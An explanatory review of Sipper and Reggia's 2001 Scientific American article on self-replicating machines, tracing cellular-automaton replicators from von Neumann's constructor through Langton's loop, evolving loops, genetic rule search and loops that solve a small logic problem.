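# Moshe Sipper and James Reggia on machines that copy themselves

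## What problem did Sipper and Reggia set out to explain?

Artificial self-replication is the study of machines that copy themselves, whether as physical devices or as patterns in a computer simulation. The mathematician John von Neumann founded the subject in the late 1940s, and it stayed mostly theoretical for fifty years. Two computer scientists, Moshe Sipper and James Reggia, described those fifty years for general readers in *Go Forth and Replicate*, published in Scientific American in August 2001. Sipper taught computer science at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and was a visiting researcher at the Logic Systems Laboratory in Lausanne. Reggia was a professor of computer science and neurology at the University of Maryland. Both had designed replicators, so part of the article is first-hand. They claimed that machines can copy themselves, that simulations show how, and that the same principles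 shed light on living cells. They added briefly at the end that such machines would probably do more good than harm.

Much of the article condenses Sipper's academic survey, *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998), which includes the cell counts and references that a magazine leaves out. Sipper also kept a web catalogue of replicators, *Artificial Self-Replication*, last updated in February 2015, and wrote a popular book, *Machine Nature* (2002), about the wider field of software and hardware modelled on living things. The 2008 version on Scientific American's website has the same argument and nearly the same text as the original. The editors changed "Forty years ago" to "Almost 50 years ago", updated Sipper's job and dropped the pointers to old issues.

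### A blueprint that contains itself

If a machine builds its copy from a blueprint that is part of the machine, a complete blueprint has to include a drawing of itself, which has to include another drawing of itself, and so on without end. Sipper and Reggia compare this to asking an architect for a perfect plan of their own studio. The plan is in the studio, so it must contain a miniature of itself. If the architect leaves the miniature out, the builders will build a studio with a blank space where the plan should be, and nobody can build a third studio from the second.

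Von Neumann solved this by using the description twice. First the machine follows it as instructions and builds a new machine, complete except for its description. Then it copies the description mark by mark, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new machine. In the same way, the architect's plan can show the studio and a photocopier without showing the plan itself. The builders construct both, photocopy the plan and leave the copy in the new studio.

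Simple notation shows how von Neumann's machine avoids the regress. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin describe the machine as a building unit A, a copying unit B and a control unit C that runs the other two. If d(X) is the description of X, the starting machine is A + B + C together with d(A + B + C). Unit A reads the description and builds a new A + B + C, and unit B copies the description. The result is again A + B + C together with d(A + B + C), and no step requires a description of the description.

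Living cells do something similar. Sipper and Reggia match the interpreting step with translation, in which a cell builds proteins from messenger RNA, and the copying step with transcription, in which it copies DNA into messenger RNA. Sipper had drawn the same parallel in a 1995 primer, *An Introduction to Artificial Life*. The first match is fine, but the second is a bit off. Transcription makes a working copy for use inside the same cell, while the DNA that a daughter cell inherits comes from a separate process, DNA replication. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, pair the blind copying with DNA replication instead, which fits von Neumann's scheme better. Either way von Neumann had the two uses worked out before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953. (He was not ahead of the discovery that DNA carries heredity, as Sipper wrote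 in the survey. That experiment dates from 1944.)

A machine can avoid the regress without a stored description. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that von Neumann also considered a machine that examines its own body piece by piece and builds the copy as it goes, so a complete description never exists. Richard Laing worked out machines of this kind in the 1970s, but most later research used stored descriptions.

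### Von Neumann's machine and its successors

To prove that the scheme works, von Neumann needed a world simple enough for him to specify every part of a machine exactly. Following a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he used what computer scientists now call a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few possible states. All the cells update together, step by step, under one local rule, which determines a cell's next state from the current states of its neighbourhood, usually the cell itself and the four cells beside it. A "machine" is a pattern of states, and it "moves" or "builds" when cells change state in a certain order. Because the model leaves out energy and spare parts, it isolates the question Sipper and Reggia cared about, which is how information has to flow for copying to happen.

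Each cell in von Neumann's automaton can be in one of 29 states, and its neighbourhood has five cells, so the rule has to cover 29⁵ combinations, or about 20.5 million. In this grid he designed a universal constructor, a machine with an arm that can build any pattern at rest from a description on its input tape. The arm lays out quiet cells and then sends in a pulse to start them. If the tape describes the constructor, and a step is added to copy the tape, the constructor builds another constructor. Self-replication is a special case of this far more general ability, and Sipper remarks that the design is complicated if one only wants copying. Sipper found estimates of the machine's size from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Some of that spread may depend on whether the count includes the tape, which in later versions is much bigger than the machine.

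In 1968, Edgar Codd cut the number of states per cell from von Neumann's 29 to 8. The rule then covers only 8⁵ (32,768) combinations, but the machine grows to about 100 million cells by Sipper's figure. In the late 1960s, Alvy Ray Smith proved that a self-copying machine can exist without designing one in detail. His proof takes two pages, while von Neumann's fills a book because it specifies the constructor part by part. Smith showed that universal computation is enough, without universal construction, because the problem of building a copy reduces to a problem of computing one.

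Smith's proof shows that computation suffices for self-replication in a suitable grid, but not every cellular automaton that can run every program can support replicators. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing a one-dimensional automaton in which moving heads, like those of a Turing machine, can carry out any computation. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and a head that runs into another's marks halts at once. Every head can therefore compute in its own region, but no information passes from one head to the next, so nothing beyond trivial copying is possible.

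### What people have simulated since

Sipper and Reggia wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet simulated all of von Neumann's constructor. The sentence remains in the 2008 version, but it is now out of date. The closest attempt they could have cited was by Umberto Pesavento, who had a working constructor with Renato Nobili in 1994. Pesavento and Nobili used 32 states instead of 29, adding three to let signals cross.

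The description that Pesavento published as *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) shows the two uses of the tape very concretely. The tape is a row of cells standing for 0s and 1s, and the machine goes over it several times:

1. It reads where the new tape should go.
2. It measures the tape, moving the writing arm out one step for each bit.
3. It copies the tape. For a 1 the arm writes a cell, for a 0 it leaves a blank, and the meaning of the bits plays no part.
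4. It switches its internal wiring and reads the same bits in groups of five, as orders. The group 11001 moves the arm right, 10101 moves it up, 10011 moves it down, and most other groups give the state of the next cell to build.

Copying comes before building here, the reverse of the order in the magazine article. It makes no difference to the logic.

Pesavento had not seen the machine finish a copy when the paper appeared. Sipper blamed the size of the tape. Pesavento's explanation, quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), was that the tape would fit but sending signals up and down such a long reading arm might be slow. In 2008 programmers solved the problem by extending hashlife, an algorithm that saves work by reusing results for recurring patterns, to von Neumann's and Nobili's rules in the free simulator Golly. This cut a run that would have taken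 years to minutes. Golly now ships with the Nobili-Pesavento machine and a complete replicator in the original 29 states.

Codd's machine is the exception. In *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer*, Hutton (2010) corrected some minor errors in the design and built it in Golly, where it took up 284 million cells. At Golly's speed of 50 million steps a second, a full copy would still take about 1,000 years, or more than 10¹⁸ steps. Hutton also repeats a story that Codd took up the problem to win a beer from a fellow student.

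| Machine | States per cell | Size in cells | Full copy simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1940s | 29 | 50,000 to 200,000 (estimates) | Design left unfinished |
| Codd, 1968 | 8 | 284 million as built in 2010 | No |
| Devore, early 1970s | 8 | About 100,000 | Yes |
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1994 | 32 | 6,329, plus a tape of 145,315 | Yes |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589, plus a tape of 294,844 | Yes |

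No machine that has completed a copy of itself matches von Neumann's design cell for cell, because he died in 1957 with parts of it missing and other people filled the gaps in their own ways. But these machines do what he said such a machine would do, in one case under exactly his rule. Sipper and Reggia expected a constructor to be even more complicated in the Game of Life, John Conway's two-state automaton. Adam Goucher's post *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), on the blog Complex Projective 4-Space, presents a universal constructor there whose number of offspring can grow without limit, the first of its kind in that automaton.

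### Copying that does not count

At the other extreme, copying can be so easy that we learn very little from it. Sipper and Reggia give an example with one kind of component, written "+", and one rule: a cell becomes + if exactly one of its four neighbours is +, and becomes empty otherwise.

A single + sits on an empty grid. At the first step, each of the four cells around it has exactly one + beside it, so all four become +, while the original has none beside it and vanishes. At the second step, the centre has four +'s around it and each diagonal cell has two, so those cells stay empty. Only the cells two squares straight up, down, left and right of the centre qualify, so there are again four +'s. No cell touches more than one of these, so at the third step each produces four new ones, making sixteen. The counts run 1, 4, 4, 16, and the fourth step drops back to 4. The article's statement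 that each new + "grows likewise" suggests steadier multiplication than the rule produces. Still, the rule does make copies, since after two steps there are four isolated +'s where there was one.

Sipper and Reggia object that there is no "significant machine" here. A + has no parts and contains no instructions, and the rule alone produces the copies. The problem is even clearer with the parity rule, a closely related rule that turns a cell on when an odd number of cells in its neighbourhood are on. Every pattern copies itself under the parity rule, including, according to Complex Projective 4-Space, a photograph of Edward Fredkin, the computer scientist associated with the rule. Sayama and Nehaniv attribute such cases to the "physics" of the grid and class them with the growth of crystals.

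It is much harder to say where the line falls. Edward Moore's 1962 criterion requires only that, for any number N, the grid eventually holds at least N copies of the pattern, and the + meets it easily. Sipper and Reggia wanted the replicator to be complex "in some sense", for example by having several different components that interact to produce the copy, which also gives it somewhere to store a self-description. They did not offer this as a test, and they admitted that no one had a satisfactory one. A test based on complexity would have to specify how many kinds of component are enough and how much they must interact. Asking whether the pattern or the rule does the copying doesn't help, because in a cellular automaton the rule does everything, in von Neumann's constructor as much as in the +. Christopher Langton, whose small self-copying loop of 1984 changed the field, required a replicator's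 instructions to be both executed and blindly copied. That excludes the +, but it also excludes machines that copy themselves by self-inspection, which von Neumann was willing to accept.

Cotler and colleagues have since proposed a necessary condition. Some bounded pattern must stay active for at least two time steps and give rise to arbitrarily many copies that go through the same activity. They call this a minimal requirement, and even the + seems to meet its informal wording. At step twelve the grid holds sixteen +'s, far enough apart that each begins to spread just as the first one did, and the number of copies grows without limit in later steps. The gap that Sipper and Reggia acknowledged in 2001 is therefore still open.

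### Replication and reproduction

Sipper also distinguishes replication from reproduction. Replication is a developmental process that yields an exact duplicate of the parent. Reproduction is an evolutionary process that involves mutation or crossover (the mixing of two parents' descriptions), so the offspring vary and a population can evolve. Most researchers write "reproduction" for both, which Sipper calls the somewhat less correct choice.

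The difference between replication and reproduction matters for understanding von Neumann, because he wanted reproduction. Taylor and Dorin stress that he saw self-copying and evolution as a way to get very complex machines that could solve hard problems, and that he required heritable mutation for this reason. Heritable mutation is possible because his machine uses its description in two ways. If one mark on the tape changes, the building unit makes a different offspring, and the copying unit, which copies the marks without interpreting them, passes the changed tape on. Damage to the machine's body is not recorded on the tape, so the offspring do not inherit it. This works in principle, but Pesavento warned that in practice von Neumann's machines are too rigid and tolerate faults too poorly to be good models of living things. By the same distinction, Langton's loop, though influential, replicates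 but does not reproduce.

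## How does a small loop of cells copy itself?

Von Neumann and Codd obtained self-replication as a by-product of machines that could build anything. Von Neumann had asked what organisation is sufficient for a machine to copy itself, and his design showed that universal construction is. In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, Langton (1984) asked what organisation is necessary. He built a small pattern that copies itself without universal construction or the universal computation used in Smith's proof.

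Earlier researchers insisted on universal construction because it excludes cases like the multiplying +. Langton thought it excluded too much, and instead required that a machine use its description in the same two ways as von Neumann's machine.

### A clock that became a replicator

The idea for the loop came from a minor part of Codd's machine. Codd's "wires" are rows of core cells in state 1, with a sheath of cells in state 2 on either side. A signal is a pair of cells in the core, with the front cell in state 4, 5, 6 or 7 and the cell behind it in state 0. The rules move the pair one cell along the wire at each step. Where the wire forks, one copy of the signal goes down each branch.

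Codd bent a wire into a closed loop with one exit and used it as a clock. A signal circles the loop and sends out a copy each time it passes the exit, so the copies leave at regular intervals. Langton saw that the loop could also serve as a memory, storing a program as signals that circulate indefinitely. These signals are already the construction orders, so the loop doesn't need von Neumann's tape, the arm that reads it or the circuits that decode it.

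A loop must have room for the instructions to build a structure as big as itself, but Codd's code used six cells of wire to order an extension of one cell. Langton made the loop square, so that it only has to store the instructions for one side and one corner and carry them out four times. These instructions were still too long in Codd's code, so Langton changed the rules of the automaton to make each signal do more. Lengthening a wire had taken two signals, a 7 and then a 6, but now took only a 7. A left turn took two signals instead of four, and signals could follow each other more closely. The new signals were less general as a set, which Langton accepted because he no longer wanted to build arbitrary patterns.

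The finished loop uses eight states, counting the empty one, and has 86 occupied cells in a 10-by-15 rectangle. Its program consists of eight signals, six 7s and two 4s. The signals travel anticlockwise, and each one splits at the lower right corner, where the construction arm leaves the loop. One copy continues round the loop and the other goes down the arm. When a 7 reaches the tip, the arm grows by one cell. When the pair of 4s arrives, the arm turns left. Each pass of the program builds one side and one corner of the new loop, and on the fourth side the arm runs into itself and fuses.

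At the new junction, signals that used to follow one another collide and produce two new signals, 5 and 6. The 5 goes back towards the parent, erasing the connection behind it, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. The 6 goes into the child and starts an arm there. After 151 steps, the child is identical to the parent as it was at the start, including its program, and the parent's arm points up instead of right.

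In empty space the first loop has four children, one on each side. Those children have room for only two each. When a loop finds a site occupied, it pulls its arm back and a sheath cell blocks the wire. The signals run into the block and disappear one by one, leaving an empty loop that does nothing. Langton compared the colony to a coral reef, with a living edge around a dead core. All the loops start out identical, so how many children each one has depends only on its neighbours.

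### How much smaller can a loop be?

In 1988 R. C. Newman estimated a lower limit on the probability of life arising by chance, assuming that Langton's loop was close to the simplest possible replicator. Byl (1989), in *Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata*, found this assumption wrong. He removed the inner wall of the loop's sheath, used a single signal for a left turn, and merged the two signals that separate parent from child. The resulting loop has 12 cells and six states, and copies itself in 25 steps. It needs 57 rules, compared with 108 for Langton's, counted the same way.

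Byl could use smaller patterns by relaxing the requirements for self-copying. With a few extra rules, a 10-cell pattern makes two exact copies and then can make no more. An 8-cell pattern produces one 11-cell pattern, which then copies itself exactly.

Byl had kept the outer wall of the sheath, but Reggia, Armentrout and colleagues found in *Simple Systems Exhibiting Self-Directed Replication*, published in Science in 1993, that a loop can copy itself without any sheath. Codd had introduced the sheath because the tip of an arm needs a way to tell forward from back and left from right, and later designers believed it was essential. Reggia's group instead put a small cap of cells at the tip, which moves forward as the arm grows and gives it a direction. A 32-cell loop of this kind runs Langton's program in different symbols and takes practically the same time. They then shrank the design to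 a two-by-two square with an arm one cell long, which has five cells and uses six states.

Reggia, Chou and Lohn (1998) compared the loops on one scale in *Cellular Automata Models of Self-Replicating Systems*. They preferred to count only the rules that change a cell's state during one replication, leaving out those that deal with crowding.

| Loop | Cells | States | Steps per copy | State-changing rules used |
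|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langton | 86 | 8 | 151 | 101 |
| Reggia, without sheath | 32 | 8 | 150 | 104 |
| Byl | 12 | 6 | 26 | 60 |
| Reggia, smallest | 5 | 6 | 17 | 35 |
| Reggia, with directional parts | 6 | 8 | 10 | 31 |

The smallest loops use fewer rules as well as fewer cells, so their size isn't just a result of moving work from the pattern into the rules. Langton did move work into the rules when he redefined Codd's signals, and the 32-cell loop is less than half the size of Langton's but uses slightly more rules. Langton's loop erases its program when it runs out of room, but Byl's loop and the five-cell loop do not. The designers also wrote each set of rules by hand for one particular loop, so a five-cell pattern copies itself only under the rules made for it.

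### Components that point

The last loop in the table depends on a finding, mentioned briefly in Scientific American, that rules are often simpler when the components are not symmetrical. Von Neumann had used directional components, such as an arrow whose state depends on whether it points up, right, down or left. Codd argued that symmetrical components gave a simpler model, and Langton and Byl followed him.

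Reggia and colleagues tested this by building four loops of different sizes in two versions each. Both versions had eight states. In one, all eight were symmetrical. In the other, four of the eight were the four positions of a single arrow, which left only five kinds of thing, counting empty space. The arrow versions needed fewer rules at every size:

| Cells in loop | Rules, symmetrical parts | Rules, with arrow |
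|---|---|---|
| 48 | 104 | 52 |
| 32 | 104 | 52 |
| 10 | 54 | 35 |
| 6 | 49 | 31 |

An arrow at the tip of an arm already has a front, a left and a right, so the automaton doesn't need a sheath or a cap to supply them. This reduces the number of rules more than the copying time, since three of the four pairs take the same time to within one step. The finding also fits chemistry better than Codd's view did, because the parts of self-replicating molecules generally have a definite orientation.

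The evidence comes from four pairs of hand-made loops from one group, so it does not prove that directional parts always help. The rule counts are also upper limits, since a shorter set of rules might exist for either version. Still, the difference is large, and it remains when a program merges rules that differ only in irrelevant neighbours. For the six-cell arrow loop, merging cuts the full list of replication rules from 58 to 20.

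### A replicator made of chess pieces

Readers of Scientific American could run one of these loops by hand with two chess sets, using one board for the current step and the other for the next. The article doesn't give the loop's origin, but it is the six-cell arrow loop from the last table. The game uses a knight to represent the arrow, and each step matches the frames that Reggia and colleagues printed in 1998.

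The neighbourhood is the usual five squares, and if no rule applies, nothing changes.

- **Bishop or rook.** It becomes a pawn.
- **Knight.** It becomes a bishop if there is a bishop directly behind it or on its left. Otherwise it disappears if any neighbouring square is occupied.
- **Pawn.** It changes only if there is a knight beside it, and then it becomes a knight. If a neighbouring knight has its back to the pawn, the new knight faces the opposite way from that one. Failing that, if exactly one pawn is beside it, the new knight faces that pawn. Failing that too, it faces the same way as the neighbouring knight.
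- **Empty square.** Two neighbouring knights produce a rook if at least one of them faces the square. A single neighbouring knight facing the square produces a knight turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise from it. If the only occupied neighbour is a rook, or a knight whose left side is towards the square, the result is a pawn. Three neighbouring pawns produce a knight facing the fourth, empty side.

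In the trace below, squares are written as (column, row). Rows are counted upward, so negative rows lie below the starting loop. K is a knight, shown with the direction it faces, B is a bishop, and P is a pawn.

| Step | Knights | Bishops | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K east (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,1), (1,1), (2,0), (3,0) |
| 1 | K west (1,1), K east (2,0) | (1,0) | (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) |
| 2 | K south (0,1), K east (3,0) | (1,1), (2,0) | (0,0), (1,0) |
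| 3 | K east (0,0), K north (4,0) | (0,1), (3,0) | (1,0), (1,1), (2,0), (3,1) |
| 8 | K north (1,0), K west (4,1) | (0,0), (4,0) | (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (3,0), (3,1), (3,-1), (3,-2) |
| 9 | K north (1,1), K south (3,1) | (1,0), (4,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,2), (1,3), (3,0), (4,0), (3,-1), (3,-2) |

The program is the knight with the bishop behind it. At the start, the knight stands at (1,0), the corner where the arm leaves the loop, with one pawn above it in the loop and another to its right in the arm. Both pawns become knights at step 1. At step 2 the bishop, now in the corner, is on the left of one knight and behind the other, so both knights become bishops. One knight and bishop have now become two pairs, one circulating in the loop and one moving out along the arm. This copying is blind, because it does not depend on what a knight will later cause to be built.

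The marker is interpreted at the tip of the arm. At step 2 the outgoing knight is on the arm's last square, facing empty board. The rules for empty squares now apply for the first time, and at step 3 a knight facing north appears in front of it, at (4,0), and a pawn on its left, at (3,1). The same marker that was copied at the corner thus works here as an instruction to extend and turn left. At step 4 the new knight produces another at (4,1), facing west, which completes the child's two-by-two square.

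Under the rules, the bishop keeps the program going. A knight with a bishop behind it or on its left turns into a bishop as the signal moves on, while a knight without one disappears as soon as it has a neighbour. Scientific American describes the bishop as setting the length of the loop's sides, which means little when a side is two squares long.

Knights without bishops separate the two loops. At step 3 the gap at (2,1) has pawns on three sides, so at step 4 a stray knight appears there, facing north. By step 5 it has produced one knight above the gap, at (2,2), and one below, at (2,0), on the arm that joins the loops. The lower knight vanishes at step 6, which cuts the arm. The arm's outer square, (3,0), remains as a corner of the child. At step 6 a rook also appears above the parent, at (1,2), where two knights meet. At step 7 it becomes a pawn and produces a second pawn beyond it. The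 two pawns form the parent's new arm. The child grows an arm in the same way one step later, starting with a rook that appears under it at step 7.

At step 8 there are two separate loops of six pieces each. At step 9 the parent is the starting pattern rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, ready to build upwards. The child reaches the same stage at step 10, but it is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise from the starting pattern and will build downwards.

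### Replicators that build only themselves

One limitation of all these loops, as Sipper wrote in his web catalogue, is that they only copy themselves and cannot compute or construct anything else. *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer* (Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd, 1996) described a field divided between machines that could do elaborate things but were too complex to simulate and machines that ran easily but only copied themselves. The paper's solution was a loop that carries a program. Langton pointed out that a storage loop could hold other signals. A loop filled only with orders to extend would lengthen its arm for ever, but it would no longer copy itself.

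Langton argued that a self-copying machine need not be a universal constructor. He wrote that no living thing has been shown to be one, and that the first self-copying molecules almost certainly were not. Requiring universal construction would exclude bacteria. Sipper later made the stronger claim that natural systems are probably not capable of universal construction.

This argument justifies calling the loop a replicator, but it does less to answer the complaint about usefulness. Living cells can't build everything, but unlike Langton's loop, they can build more than copies of themselves. A bacterium can make proteins from genes it never had before, which is how drug companies get insulin from bacteria.

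In *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* (2004), Salzberg and Sayama argued that Langton had kept von Neumann's two uses of the description but not the heritable mutation von Neumann wanted, and that it is a mistake to see the loop as a simplified version of von Neumann's machine. They ranked the loop level with trivial replicators like the + on a scale of heredity. The comparison with nature strengthens their objection, because bacteria inherit mutations even though they may not be universal constructors.

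## Can self-copying patterns arise unaided, evolve and compute?

Langton's loop needs a designer to write the rules and put the first loop on the grid. In the 1990s, Reggia's group at Maryland tried to do without the hand-placed loop in one project and without the hand-written rules in another. Other researchers, including Sipper, designed loops that did more than copy themselves.

### Loops from a random grid

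In *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space* (1996), a dissertation that Reggia supervised, Chou built an automaton in which loops form without anyone placing the first one. The grid starts with a random scatter of loose components. Chou and Reggia published the experiment in 1997, and Reggia, Lohn and Chou explain how it works in *Self-Replicating Structures* (1998). Each cell holds eight bits, enough for 256 states, but the rules treat the bits as four separate fields.

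| Field | Bits | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Component | 4 | Which part is in the cell, such as a piece of wire, an arrow (grow) or an L (turn left) |
| Special | 2 | Unusual events, such as a new branch, a blocked path or a loop breaking up |
| Growth | 1 | A stimulus that can lengthen a loop's instructions |
| Bound | 1 | Whether the cell belongs to a loop or is loose |

The neighbourhood has nine cells because it includes the diagonals. (Sipper's catalogue lists five, which seems to be a slip.)

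Loose components follow rules adapted from the Game of Life. An empty cell with exactly three occupied neighbours becomes occupied, an occupied cell with two or three occupied neighbours stays occupied, and any other occupied cell empties. These rules keep the loose components changing until four happen to form the smallest loop, a two-by-two square. Each cell in the square has the other three in its neighbourhood, so all four detect the loop at the same step and set their bound bits. They then follow the rules for loops. The cells around them clear, and the loop starts to grow an arm.

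Earlier loops grew in empty space, where the designer could foresee every event, but these loops run into each other and into loose parts. When copying fails, a failure state spreads through the loop and its parts come loose. The L signal leaves a growth bit behind in the cell where it dies. If a growth bit turns up in the right cell of another loop as that loop starts an arm, the loop repeats the last arrow in its instructions. The child's sides are then one cell longer, and its children inherit the longer instructions. These are the mutations triggered by debris that Scientific American described. The rules are deterministic, so the same starting grid always gives the same history, but the accidents depend on so many earlier details that they are random for practical purposes.

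Reggia and colleagues show one run on a 40-by-40 grid that starts a quarter full. By step 500, the grid has loops of two-by-two and three-by-three cells. At step 3,000, the largest loop is eight-by-eight and about to produce a nine-by-nine. By step 5,000, the big loops have mostly destroyed each other, leaving a single intact ten-by-ten loop. At step 7,500, the large loops are gone and new three-by-three loops have appeared.

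They also ran 81 simulations on grids from 50-by-50 to 200-by-200, with starting densities from 10% to 50%. Loops emerged in 80 of them and usually persisted indefinitely. According to Scientific American, loops appeared reliably once the density passed a certain threshold. Any such threshold must lie near or below 10%, because Reggia and colleagues found the result fairly insensitive to the starting conditions.

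The loops evolve only in a narrow sense. A growth bit can only make the next loop bigger, and the designers wrote the rules so that the bigger loop would work. After a few thousand steps, the average size and number of loops fluctuate around steady levels.

Hiroki Sayama's 1999 evoloops, which descend from Langton's loop, vary without a growth bit. They use nine states and a five-cell neighbourhood. The ninth state dissolves a loop that malfunctions, which frees space for others. When two loops collide, their circulating signals can change, and some of the changed loops still copy themselves. Nothing in the rules measures fitness or treats a loop as an individual. Sayama found that smaller loops did better and that the population gradually evolved towards the smallest ones.

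Sayama and Nehaniv call evoloops the first cellular automaton with true Darwinian evolution. They do not mention Chou and Reggia in their review, whose loops also pass on changes, so whether evoloops were first depends on how much importance one gives to natural selection. Evoloops have the stronger claim, because their variation comes from collisions between loops and the smaller loops then outbreed the larger ones. When Salzberg and Sayama tracked the instructions of every loop in a simulation, they found much more variety than expected, and the loops kept evolving long after they had reached the smallest size. But Sayama and Nehaniv report that in nearly all such systems one or a few successful types come to dominate, and nobody knows a general way to prevent it.

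### Searching for the rules

Jason Lohn and Reggia reversed the problem by fixing a small pattern and looking for rules that would make it copy itself. In *Automatic Discovery of Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata* (1997), they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps, mixes and mutates the better candidates over many generations. Each candidate was a rule table listing the next state for every possible neighbourhood. The algorithm held 100 tables at a time, ran each for 15 steps from the same starting pattern, scored the result and bred the next 100 tables from the better ones.

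They shortened the tables by letting a cell detect what kind of component was beside it but not which way that component pointed. With three kinds of component, a table then has 838 entries. (The paper gives 14,787 entries for the standard version, but its own formula gives that number for two kinds and 92,872 for three.) Each entry can be any of 13 states, so there are still about 10⁹³³ possible short tables.

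The obvious score is the number of copies a table produces. It fails because random tables produce none. Every table gets zero, the algorithm has no reason to prefer one to another, and the search is no better than guessing. Comparing the grid with a picture of the finished copies doesn't work well either, because a pattern changes shape while it copies itself and nobody knows in advance where or when the copies will appear. Lohn and Reggia needed to give credit for partial progress, so they combined three measures:

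F = 0.05 G + 0.75 P + 0.20 R

- **G, growth.** For each kind of component, a step scores 1 if the number of that component rises, ½ if it stays the same and 0 if it falls. G is the average.
- **P, relative position.** This is the share of neighbours that are in the same relative position as in the starting pattern, averaged over the run. If the pattern has a B to the right of its A, a table earns credit for any A with a B to its right, even if the rest of the pattern is missing. A component scores nothing until there are at least two of it.
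- **R, replicants.** R = 1/(1 + e^(4−r)), where r is the largest number of separate, complete copies at any step. R is about 0.02 with no copies and 0.5 with four.

A second genetic algorithm helped choose the weights. In the run the paper plots, growth rises first, correct positions accumulate more slowly, and copies start to multiply near generation 150. R then jumps and the search settles. This run seems to be the source of Scientific American's statement that the process usually takes about 150 generations. The paper calls the run typical but gives no average, and searches could run for up to 2,000 generations. With all the weight on G, P or R alone, 100 runs on a three-component pattern found nothing.

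| Components in pattern | Successes in 100 runs, short tables | Successes in 100 runs, standard tables | Successes by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 49 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Scientific American describes only the four-component case, which is the weakest. Its two successes in 100 prove that suitable rules exist, since anyone can run them, but by the paper's own test it would take five successes to show that the algorithm beats random search at this size. Each four-component experiment took about a week on 40 processors.

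The replicators travel and drop copies as they go, which no replicator designed by people had done before. One starts as a row of three components, A, B and C, with a D under the B. It moves to the right and returns to its original form every three steps. By step 4 it has left behind a copy, rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which moves upwards. A second copy follows at step 7. Leftover pieces near the starting point form two more copies, one of which gets stuck because of crowding.

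These patterns have no loop, no arm and no visible self-description. Sipper and Reggia suggested that this may bear on how the earliest biological replicators began, and wrote of a continuum between nonliving and living structures. The experiment is weak support for that, because the rule table holds the information that a genome would carry, and the algorithm fitted that table to one particular pattern. Early molecules had to work with the chemistry that already existed. The result does show that a self-description is not always necessary, and the method scales better than the first yields suggested. *Computational Discovery of Instructionless Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata* later used genetic programming, which evolves programs, to find rules for patterns of 50 components or more. Those patterns also had no identifiable instruction sequence or construction arm.

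### Loops that carry a program

In 1995 Gianluca Tempesti, at the Lausanne laboratory where Sipper worked, built a loop that runs a small program after copying itself. The automaton has ten states and a nine-cell neighbourhood. To make room for the program, Tempesti moved more of the copying work into the automaton's few hundred rules and interleaved the program with the copying instructions. Once complete, the daughter loop signals its parent, which sends it the program. The daughter then runs it, drawing the letters LSL, for Logic Systems Laboratory, inside itself.

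The space along a loop limits how long such a program can be. Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd overcame this limit in 1996 by attaching two tapes to the loop, one for a program and one for data. The loop copies itself and both tapes, then runs the program. In principle it can run any program. Their example checks whether the brackets in an expression match. The automaton needs 63 states and, according to Reggia and colleagues, roughly 8,500 rules that change a cell's state. Sipper points out that most entries in the full table leave the cell as it is, so the machine is practical to simulate, and the team simulated all of it.

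Every descendant gets the same program and data, so a thousand loops compute the same answer a thousand times. Sayama and Nehaniv make the more basic objection that the extra computing power is an inessential "add-on", because the loops do not use it to copy themselves or to evolve. That is fair if the aim is to understand life, but it matters less if the aim is a useful machine, as it was for Sipper and Reggia at this point in the article.

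### Solving a logic problem by copying

Chou and Reggia found a use for many loops in 1998 by giving each one different data. Their problem was satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They used this formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

(not-x1 or x3) and (x1 or not-x2) and (x2 or not-x3)

All three brackets, or clauses, have to be true. There are eight possible assignments.

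| x1 x2 x3 | Result |
|---|---|
| 000 | Satisfies the formula |
| 001 | Fails the third clause |
| 010 | Fails the second clause |
| 011 | Fails the second clause |
| 100 | Fails the first clause |
| 101 | Fails the third clause |
| 110 | Fails the first clause |
| 111 | Satisfies the formula |

Under these clauses, if x1 is true then so is x3, if x3 is true then so is x2, and if x2 is true then so is x1, so all three must have the same value.

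The first loop carries AAA, where A means "not yet decided". When it copies itself, it replaces the first A with 0 in the parent and 1 in the child, so at step 44 there are two loops, 0AA and 1AA. By step 82 there are four: 00A, 01A, 10A and 11A. Every cell of the grid monitors one clause. It reads the signals that pass through it and destroys the loop if they break that clause. The loop 01A breaks the second clause whatever its last value is, so a monitor starts to erase it at step 84. The other three copy themselves, giving six loops at step 124. Monitors remove four of these, leaving only 000 and 111 at step 134.

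The loops list the possibilities systematically, not at random, although Scientific American describes the solutions as having "mutated" during replication. The example is also easy, because each clause has two variables and fast methods for such formulas have existed for decades. As far as anyone knows, SAT becomes hard when clauses may have three variables.

The number of assignments doubles with each variable, so n variables have 2ⁿ. The number of loops also doubles with each generation, but only while they have room. In a cellular automaton, no influence travels faster than one cell per step. With a five-cell neighbourhood, a single cell can affect at most 2t² + 2t + 1 cells in t steps, or about 2t². Even if each loop took up just one cell, 2t² would have to be at least about 2ⁿ to hold all the assignments at once, so t would have to be of order 2^(n/2). For 20 variables that is more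 than 700 steps, and for 100 it is about 8 × 10¹⁴. Real loops take longer because they take up more cells as variables are added. Chou used three-by-three loops for three variables and four-by-four loops for six.

An ordinary computer that tries the assignments one at a time may need 2ⁿ tries, but it needs very little memory. The loops can at best reduce the time to its square root, and they need a grid of at least 2ⁿ cells to do so.

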